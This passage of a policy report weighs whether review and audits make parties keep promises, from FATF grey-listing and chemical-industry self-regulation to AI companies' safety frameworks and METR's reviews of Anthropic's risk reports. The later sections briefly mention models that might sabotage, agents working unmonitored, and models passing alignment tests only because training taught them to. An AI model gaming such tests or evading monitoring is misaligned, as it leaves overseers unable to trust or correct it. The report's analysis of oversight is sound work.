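Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* examined conduct directly, though it covered public criticism in general rather than scheduled meetings. She counted Amnesty International reports and press releases, articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then compared these counts with the records of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000.

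In many of her tests, governments that were criticized later held elections or strengthened political rights, but didn't reduce political terror, meaning killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Torture and disappearances were slightly more common in the year after broad international criticism. When she looked up to ten years ahead, she found no clear fall in terror.

Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons. A government can pass an election law more easily than it can control every police officer and prison guard. Some rulers also replace one abuse with another. They hold the election that foreigners want, but have members of the opposition beaten to avoid losing.

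Hafner-Burton's numbers support the pattern only loosely. In the basic model, the improvement in political rights was too small to distinguish from chance, and it became clearer only in some of the later tests, including one on a smaller sample of 40 countries. The effects on terror were also small. Critics may also turn to a country just as its government is becoming more violent. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this with a two-stage model, in which the result for terror was far from statistically significant.

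Other researchers have found more encouraging results. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism by human-rights organisations reduced physical abuses when domestic groups were active or when other governments and international bodies joined in. Terman is more pessimistic in a later book. She explains in UChicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires* that governments shame others most often where it is least likely to work, and that shaming can make the abuses worse.

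In any review that covers several promises, a party can improve on the one its critics are watching and put less effort into another. If reviewers score only the first, they'll record the progress but miss the reduced effort on the second.

### Chemical companies that promised to be careful

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. The accident badly damaged public trust in the whole chemical industry, and at the end of the decade its main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started the Responsible Care programme. The association's members pledged to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and preparing for emergencies. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association,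 which had no explicit penalties for members that fell behind.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals to the federal government, whether or not they belong to an association. King and Lenox weighted these figures by toxicity and, using data up to 1996, compared each factory's releases with those expected for its size and type. They found that companies with dirtier factories were more likely to join, but found no sign that membership sped up improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

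Companies that joined Responsible Care may have differed from non-members from the start. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) corrects statistically for the choice to join, using data on more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. One possible reason is that membership reassured neighbours and regulators, so companies felt less pressure to make real changes.

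The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that the programme made them about two-thirds less likely. An explosion kills workers, stops production and may bring lawsuits, so companies already had strong reasons to prevent one, and many may have learned from the codes how to do it better. Pollution mostly harms people outside the company, so companies had little reason of their own to reduce it. Together, the two studies suggest that a promise without penalties can help companies act in their own interest but will not get them to do much beyond that.

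In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Both pollution studies used data from before then, so they do not show whether certification solved the problem. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warned specifically against copying the earlier version. There is some encouraging evidence from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that includes outside audits. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that American facilities certified under it cut their emissions faster than others. But the auditors check whether a company has a management system, not how much it pollutes, so a company with a well-run system may still pollute a good deal.

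Who pays auditors also affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission pollution audits and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Under this system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants in the experiment, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that other inspectors would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

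The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, so the experiment didn't test verification alone. Neither did a trial in over 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken found that telling villages a government audit was certain, rather than 4 per cent likely, reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Auditors read out the results at village meetings, but officials caught stealing could in principle also face prosecution. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings and question officials had much less effect on average.

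The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire their own auditors. If those auditors depend on the companies for future work, they have much the same incentive as the auditors in Gujarat had before the experiment.

### Banks that read the reviews

The Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 countries in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but its members and a network of regional bodies examine how well each country follows them. Countries with serious weaknesses can end up on a public "grey list" with a plan to fix those weaknesses.

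Being on the grey list carries no official penalty. The task force does ask its members to take measures against a few countries on a separate "black list", currently headed by North Korea and Iran. But banks also read the grey list. They may have to explain to their regulators why they deal with a risky country, so some ask its customers more questions, charge them more or stop serving them.

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing made governments significantly more likely to pass laws against financing terrorism. Her argument applies only when the banks trust the reviewers' judgment and the country needs the banks.

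Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated the cost in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). In a sample of 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country went on the list. Countries often get into financial trouble for several reasons at once, so it is hard to be sure the list caused the whole fall. But even a fraction of it would be a much larger loss than a country suffers from being criticised at a UN review.

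The task force only publishes its judgment, and thousands of banks react in their own interest, so their reaction is not enforcement in the sense used here. In the earlier model, the list would raise *L*, the monthly loss after exposure. The process is also faster than the others, since the task force updates its lists three times a year. Before it takes a country off the grey list, it sends a team to check on site.

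Even this much pressure has changed laws more than practice. In a 2022 report on its own standards, the task force said that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still implemented them poorly. The banks' caution also hurts innocent parties, such as migrants sending money home and charities working in poor countries.

### Where the studies agree and where they clash

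In nearly all of these studies, review changed promises and laws more easily than behaviour. Students under review proposed targets 6 to 13 chips higher but did not reliably give more. Governments passed laws against terrorist financing faster than they learned to apply them. A review conference judged by its new commitments will therefore tend to look more successful than it is, as the Madrid meeting did in 1983.

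The findings conflict most sharply on torture. Creamer and Simmons found that repeated reviews reduced abuse, while Hafner-Burton found that abuse stayed the same or rose slightly after criticism. This may be partly because Creamer and Simmons studied recurring reviews and Hafner-Burton studied publicity. A committee that returns every four years with a specific list gives local campaigners something to prepare for, whereas press coverage is irregular. Hafner-Burton's scores for terror also came from the US State Department's annual reports, with no adjustment for observers becoming stricter or looking harder. If publicity brings more investigators into a country, they will find more torture even if the police commit no more of it than before. Creamer and Simmons chose their score partly to avoid such problems, so their finding deserves somewhat more weight, though it could still reflect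 more willing governments going through more reviews.

The studies of firms are more consistent, but there are few of them. Chemical companies that reviewed themselves polluted no less than other companies, and perhaps more. Plants in Gujarat improved when independent auditors checked them and a regulator backed the audits. None of these studies covers independent, public review of companies without a regulator, which is what a Helsinki-style meeting for AI companies would be. The evidence on that kind of review comes from states, whose leaders face pressure from newspapers, opposition parties and voters. Companies instead face pressure from customers, investors and staff, who can punish a broken promise only if they care about it and have an alternative to the company.

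## What studies of AI companies' behaviour show about their commitments

Researchers have mostly compared what AI companies promised with what they later published. Since late 2025, one outside group has also reviewed some of the evidence behind a company's claims about its own models. Nobody has run an experiment on AI companies like the one on auditors in Gujarat.

### Promises with no review date

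Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that the companies kept these promises.

They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the promise on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) became three indicators: whether the company's own staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered the listed dangers. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the text described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count.

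The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did something and did not disclose it. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company has good reason not to describe its defences against thieves. Some signatories also built few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The 17 per cent average is therefore very weak evidence of how easy the weights were to steal. A low score on public reporting is stronger evidence of a broken promise, because the companies had promised to publish.

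Even a perfect score would not show that the promises had any effect. The highest-scoring companies were mostly large developers that had signed in the first round, and they may have been testing their models anyway. Wang and colleagues could not estimate an effect because they had neither a comparison group of similar companies that had not signed nor a record of what the signatories did before July 2023. They recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they had done differently because of it. The White House had not set up such reporting or any other way to monitor the promises.

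The wording of the commitments also caused problems. The first seven signatories' promises covered models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Two months later, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A new model from a mid-ranking company could therefore fall under the second wording but not the first.

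### What the Paris deadline did

The Seoul Commitments did set one deadline: safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. That deadline can be used to test whether a scheduled meeting prompts companies to act, at least when the task is publishing a document.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which of the 20 signatories have published a framework and groups them by the date of the first public version.

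| First framework | Signatories | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 9 to 17 months before Paris |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, Magic | 6 to 8 months before |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) | The last week before the summit, or as it opened |
| Early 2025 | Nvidia | Close to the summit |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Missed |
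| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | Missed |

The first three companies had frameworks before they signed in Seoul, so the promise cannot explain why those frameworks exist. But six companies published theirs within about a week, after having more than eight months to do it, and the summit seems to be the only plausible cause. Klaus Citron's remark about homework seems to apply to companies as well as diplomats.

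The deadline may only have changed when companies published their frameworks, since they could already see that European rules would soon call for such documents. It had no visible effect on the eight signatories that missed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that the American non-profit published in July, still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a framework.

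Many of the documents that did appear on time were also incomplete. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories against their commitments and found that six had met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Its press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that had not kept every part, although Meta and xAI had both published something. The totals are consistent with METR's list, on which ten of the 16 have a framework and six do not.

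The meeting got companies to publish their frameworks, which satisfies the reporting test. The frameworks' content has to be examined to judge whether the companies also adopted the substance of what they had signed.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Several frameworks lacked the thresholds or the halting conditions that the companies had promised in Seoul. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 frameworks. Cohere's had no conditions for halting development or deployment. Magic's and Nvidia's had none for halting deployment, while Naver's, Amazon's and xAI's had none for halting development. Only the other six companies' frameworks had conditions for halting both, as the strictest promise required.

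Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French non-profit SaferAI, judged the same 12 frameworks against a more demanding standard. They took their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

The scores partly support the objection an AI company could reasonably make, that aviation has had decades to learn and that nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75 per cent for governance. But the median company scored just 20 per cent on governance, where it could copy its rivals. The median score for appointing a senior executive to be responsible for risk was zero, although this requires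 no scientific progress. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes. The criteria also mostly cover whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The scores are more useful for showing how much an outsider could hold a company to.

Whether a reviewer can prove that a company broke a commitment depends largely on how the commitment is worded. xAI's framework sets out thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could use none of them without breaking its commitment. Under Amazon's firmer policy, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" when tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. But if a reviewer found that Amazon had added only a weak filter, Amazon could answer that it had considered the filter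 appropriate. The reviewer might think that was terrible judgment, but would struggle to prove a breach.

Vague limits cause the same difficulty. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without defining them. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later, so a reviewer has nothing to check until the danger has arrived. These gaps lower the chance of exposure in the earlier model.

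The delegates in Madrid faced a similar problem with family reunification and wrote a six-month limit into the next text. The signatories of the Seoul Commitments have had no meeting where they could do the same.

A penalty does not solve the problem either. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation remains unclear. A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

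### Late reports

A promise to publish is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the document is there. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document describing what a model can do and how the developer tested it. The card came out about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises.

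The complaint was fair, because the public had been using the model in the meantime. But the Seoul text neither requires companies to publish by the day of release nor specifies whether an experimental release counts. Google could therefore consider itself on time even though its critics considered it three weeks late.

The case of xAI is clearer because the company gave a timeframe. It brought a draft framework to Paris and planned to publish a new version within three months, but took more than six. Critics noticed the missed date within days, and seeing it required no interpretation. However, xAI had stated a plan rather than made a promise, and it suffered no obvious harm from the delay.

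Both companies eventually published, which is the most encouraging thing about these cases, although we can't tell how much the criticism contributed. Both cases also concern paperwork. A late model card causes a company some embarrassment, while holding back a finished model could lose it a large part of its market.

### Rewriting the promise

When a promise was likely to become burdensome, companies usually changed the text and said so, rather than breaking the promise. The Seoul Commitments permit openly explained changes, so a signatory can weaken its framework and still comply.

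OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered the risk that a model might be unusually good at persuading people. The April 2025 version dropped this risk, which OpenAI said it would handle through its other policies. METR lists the remaining risks as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The argument for such a clause is that once a rival has put a dangerous capability on the market, a company that holds back protects fewer people and still loses customers.

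If several companies reason this way, the whole industry can become less careful while each company keeps to its written policy. One company relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has, and the competitor then points to the first company's lower standard when it next revises its own. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, and they warned that this could weaken standards collectively. They also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification or a log of the changes. Such revisions are harder to reconcile with the Seoul text.

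Anthropic made the most contested change. Until early 2026 its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3 removed this unilateral commitment and in effect replaced it with a form of review. Anthropic now puts more weight on a published roadmap and on periodic reports in which it argues that the risk from its models is acceptable.

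The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a dispute about this from October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had listed the abandoned pause among actions that he said made it hard to know what Anthropic stood for. He also listed a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said was weaker than the main policy and had no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally.

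Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility. He defended its strategy of building AI responsibly at the frontier so that others would have to match its standards, which he said works much better if the company is actually there. He also said that what Anthropic had given up for safety in the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. The company had helped to pass Senate Bill 53 when regulation was unpopular, delayed the release of its Mythos model, and run very strict filters against biological weapons.

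Some of these were expensive, and they are evidence that the company will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. But they happened without anyone having to hold Anthropic to a promise. They show what its managers wanted to do, and are weak evidence of whether a public commitment would restrain them when they wanted something else. Critics also pointed out that people had relied on the old pledge when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop could not get those years back, even though the company explained its reasons for version 3.

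It is also unresolved whether Anthropic's policy is still consistent with the Seoul text. Anthropic has removed the pause from its policy but is still on the list of Seoul signatories, although the strictest Seoul promise is much the same as that pause. Anthropic could argue that the two are consistent, since each signatory sets its own thresholds. At a Helsinki follow-up meeting, another delegation would have asked about the apparent conflict.

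The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four now made a pause depend on what competitors do. METR had listed all four as companies with conditions for halting development.

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause if other companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None committed to pausing first, and none said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. No company can currently break this promise, because its conditions have not been met and may never be.

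This is largely what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. The companies kept publishing, which demanded little of them, and rewrote the commitment that might have made them fall behind their competitors. They did so publicly and gave their reasons, so "confusion or incapacity" does not explain it well. Chayes and Chayes could correctly reply that the science had changed and that no serious review process was ever in place to discourage the companies from rewriting the commitment.

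### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to a recurring public review of the whole industry. The institute publishes it about twice a year and keeps most of the indicators the same so that readers can compare editions. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave grades from A to F, which the institute averaged.

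| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Only Meta's overall grade improved. The institute credits Meta with a new framework that describes risks in more detail, and notes that Meta and four other American developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The deadlines may therefore have contributed more to Meta's improvement than the grading did.

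The table also allows a rough comparison of signatories with non-signatories. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul Commitments, while Zhipu did. On the institute's numerical scale, where an A is worth 4, Zhipu scored 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. The institute attributed all three ratings mainly to Chinese regulation. Three companies are far too few to measure the effect of signing, but these scores are hard to reconcile with a large effect on Zhipu. Mistral, another signatory, came last of the nine companies.

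The grades are not entirely neutral. The panel judged companies on how safe their practices were in absolute terms, not on whether they had kept their promises, and each expert could weigh the indicators differently. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another for filling in the institute's own questionnaire. A company could keep every commitment it had signed and still get a poor grade because the experts thought it should have signed more.

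The index did bring the retreat from the pause pledges to more people's attention. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with it, for example. The panel recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, but Amodei was still defending it three months later. An F has not visibly harmed xAI or Mistral either. No group of firms has to take these grades into account the way banks have to take the money-laundering grey list into account.

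From mid-2026 it also became harder to attribute the companies' conduct to promises and grades alone. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the administration was in effect requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that delays a release under these conditions may be responding to the government rather than to the commitments it signed in Seoul.

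### Reviewers with access

The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further than these studies, because METR has seen material that the public has not.

The practice started with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models might act against human wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released an outside review by METR along with the report. Early the next year METR (2026) agreed with the same rating for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, although it thought several of the supporting claims were weak.

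Review sometimes changed the reports. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section on automated AI research, and the second accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Chayes and Chayes hoped review would work in much this way, with a party revising its account after someone competent questioned it. But the revision changed only the argument, and there is no evidence that Anthropic trained or released its models differently as a result.

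In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a different passage. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on the company's chats with contractors. Amodei later cited this kind of classifier as a costly commitment to safety.

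No outsider could have found this gap by reading the company's policies. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report also covered an incident in which agents with access to sensitive resources had worked unmonitored and without restrictions. A regular duty to report had brought out failures that Anthropic could otherwise have kept to itself, which is evidence in favour of periodic review. But a less candid developer could have left both episodes out.

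In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

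If the rating is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it will not stay low as the models improve. METR published several reviews in 2026, only a few months apart. That would be often enough for the racing firm in the earlier model if each review had an even chance of exposing a breach. But if reviewers doubt that they would notice the problem, the chance is well below even, and reviews would need to be much more frequent.

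METR's independence also depended on Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or stop them from publishing it. It did neither, and METR stated that its conclusions had not changed. But a company that controls the evidence and can block publication of the review has much of the power that the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

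The terms were better by November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to tell readers about any redactions and whether they mattered to the findings. This is closer to verification than anything else in the record of AI commitments, although the evidence still came from Anthropic.

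METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A reviewer and a company could thus agree about the danger and still differ on whether the models had crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy.

The thresholds had also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the rules for governing and reviewing the reports. Each change may be justified, since a threshold written before anyone had seen such models may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a reviewer who wants to know whether Anthropic has become more careful since February first has to work out how much of the difference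 comes from the new definitions. Soviet delegates in Vienna could not revise their commitments in this way and had to answer for the text of 1975.

Better access will not settle disagreements of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues that the science of auditing and verification is less developed than discussion of it suggests. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Unlike the inspectors who went to Minsk in 1987, who could recognise a tank, the auditors whom the White House signatories hire will first have to agree with the companies on what to look for.

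## How AI summits and accords have followed up on earlier promises

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, and every host after the first could have asked participants what they had done about earlier promises. No summit produced a published finding on whether a particular government or company had kept its word. The hosts set one useful deadline, but they mostly used the meetings to announce new promises. Most of the accords of late 2026 have the same weakness, although the signatories of one have since agreed to some dates.

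### The four summits

Britain convened the first summit, at Bletchley Park, to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It had no earlier summit promises to review, but the participants planned further meetings. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit in a year, according to a UK government press release (2023). The Seoul summit took place almost three weeks late and the Paris summit three months late.

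All the governments at Bletchley, including China's, agreed to a general declaration on AI safety. A smaller group backed a second statement, on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Korean summit was meant to monitor progress on the Bletchley principles and prepare for the French summit. But its best-known result was a new set of promises, the Seoul Commitments. In their own documents, the governments welcomed work done since Bletchley but did not examine any participant's record.

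At Bletchley, governments promised to support a report on the science of AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, and an interim version was ready in time for the Seoul summit. However, the report mostly assesses what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. It was not meant to judge whether governments and companies had kept their promises.

The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, so there was something specific to check. But the French government had widened the programme to five tracks, including culture and the future of work, and safety was only part of the track on trust. The final statement took note of the commitments from earlier summits but did not record which companies had met the deadline, so METR and the Midas Project had to work that out themselves.

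The New Delhi summit moved further from the Seoul promises. *Building Momentum*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the summit, describes a declaration that emphasised data on how people use AI and better models for the world's languages. These are reasonable goals, but they have little to do with whether a company would hold back a dangerous model.

| Summit | Item on earlier promises | Findings on who kept them | Next meeting | Who stayed out of the declaration |
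|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None, as the first summit | None | South Korea within six months, France in a year | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Planned as a check on the Bletchley principles | None on any named party | Paris, with company frameworks due | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | None of its own; safety was part of one track in five | None; the statement noted earlier commitments | India named as host | United States and Britain |
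| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | None | Geneva in 2027 | Neither the United States nor China |

The gaps between summits have also grown, from under seven months to almost nine and then to a year, while AI development has sped up. Yearly summits would be just frequent enough to deter the racing firm in the earlier model if each one were almost certain to expose a breach. But a summit that doesn't examine anyone's conduct is unlikely to expose a breach, however often it is held.

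Host governments have a reason to prefer new promises. Each wants its own summit to be remembered, and reporting on how well companies have kept their promises to a previous host would be awkward and bring it little credit. The organisers also changed the name each time, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. At the Helsinki follow-up meetings, by contrast, delegates had to review how earlier commitments had been carried out before they considered new proposals.

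### Proposals to turn the series into a review

Some researchers wanted Paris to be the first proper review. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. They proposed making the summit series the main international forum for tracking the Seoul Commitments. Companies would update the participants on their frameworks so that the public could scrutinise them regularly.

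They also thought that securing existing promises might be more important than strengthening them, because participants might drop out if the organisers demanded too much too quickly, especially during the change of US administration. The American refusal to sign the Paris statement soon showed that this risk was real, even though the statement required very little.

GovAI and Britain's AI Safety Institute had already tried a smaller version at a conference in November 2024, where companies gave detailed updates on the frameworks they had promised. Companies may have used the conference to improve their drafts, but by METR's dates, no signatory published its first framework in the weeks that followed. Signatories seem to have treated the summit as the deadline.

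*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo the Oxford Martin School published the month before the Paris summit, set out a more complete design. Political leaders would still meet once a year. Ministers and technical experts would meet in between to discuss new developments, prepare for the next summit and track progress on earlier commitments.

A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next and work with staff appointed by the host. The previous, current and next hosts would co-ordinate their plans, and the participants would choose each host two years ahead. One track would cover the most advanced systems. The leading AI countries would set its agenda, and the leading companies would also attend. The host would run a second, broader track on how AI could benefit the public.

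Each of these parts would help a review. A permanent staff could remember what a company had said two years earlier, a separate track would keep safety on the agenda when a host was more interested in culture or economic growth, and interim meetings would shorten the time between checks. The main weakness is that hosts would keep the final say over what their summits produced. A host that did not want to embarrass its own companies could leave the interim meeting's findings on their progress out of the summit's conclusions.

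Velasco and colleagues argued that regular meetings had already helped keep participants accountable, citing the promise made in Seoul to present frameworks in Paris. They also noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had built on the summit commitments. The code is good evidence that a summit promise can prepare the way for regulation, but weaker evidence of what such promises would achieve if no regulation followed.

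Eighteen months later, governments had adopted only a little of this design. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in an update also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. The series now had announced hosts through 2028, and more countries were taking part, but hosts still set the agenda and relied on temporary secretariats and informal rules. They again argued for a more durable secretariat, a separate track on advanced AI and technical meetings between summits. Meanwhile, the United Nations had started its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives governments another place to talk and possibly another reason to leave the summits as they are.

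About a week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised to track progress on past and future summit commitments rather than wait for governments to do it. It wrote that people must be able to say clearly what participants had agreed at each of the four summits and how far they had carried it out. Such tracking was still only a plan after four summits, which suggests that the organisers had done little of it themselves. Partnership on AI also planned to discuss progress at two UN events in 2026 and to hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit.

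An outside tracker does not need anyone's consent, which was also an advantage of Helsinki Watch. But it cannot make companies reply, and Partnership on AI is less independent than Helsinki Watch was because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded it. Its findings would carry more weight in Geneva if the Swiss government put them on the agenda and invited the companies to respond. Otherwise they may become just another scorecard, like those from METR and the Future of Life Institute.

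### Self-reports without a meeting

In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of their Hiroshima process. Its 11 points include testing models, reporting incidents and protecting systems against theft. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a framework for developers to report how they apply the code.

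The framework is a questionnaire. A company describes how it identifies and reduces risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and governs itself, and the OECD publishes the answers online. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese companies. The OECD encourages them to update their answers every year.

Unlike the summits, this arrangement has a permanent staff and a fixed set of questions. Companies cannot rewrite these questions as they can their own safety frameworks. Because every company answers the same questions, readers can compare companies, and a company that drops a safeguard will have to change its answer or leave an inaccurate one on the site.

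However, the OECD does not verify the companies' answers, and there is no meeting where a government or a rival could question the companies about them. The torture committee's experts, by contrast, question officials about their reports, so Creamer and Simmons's findings offer little support for self-reporting alone. The chemical companies in Responsible Care are a closer and less encouraging comparison.

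The questionnaire could still help a review conference. Delegates in Geneva could start from the published answers instead of spending their first days collecting basic information.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

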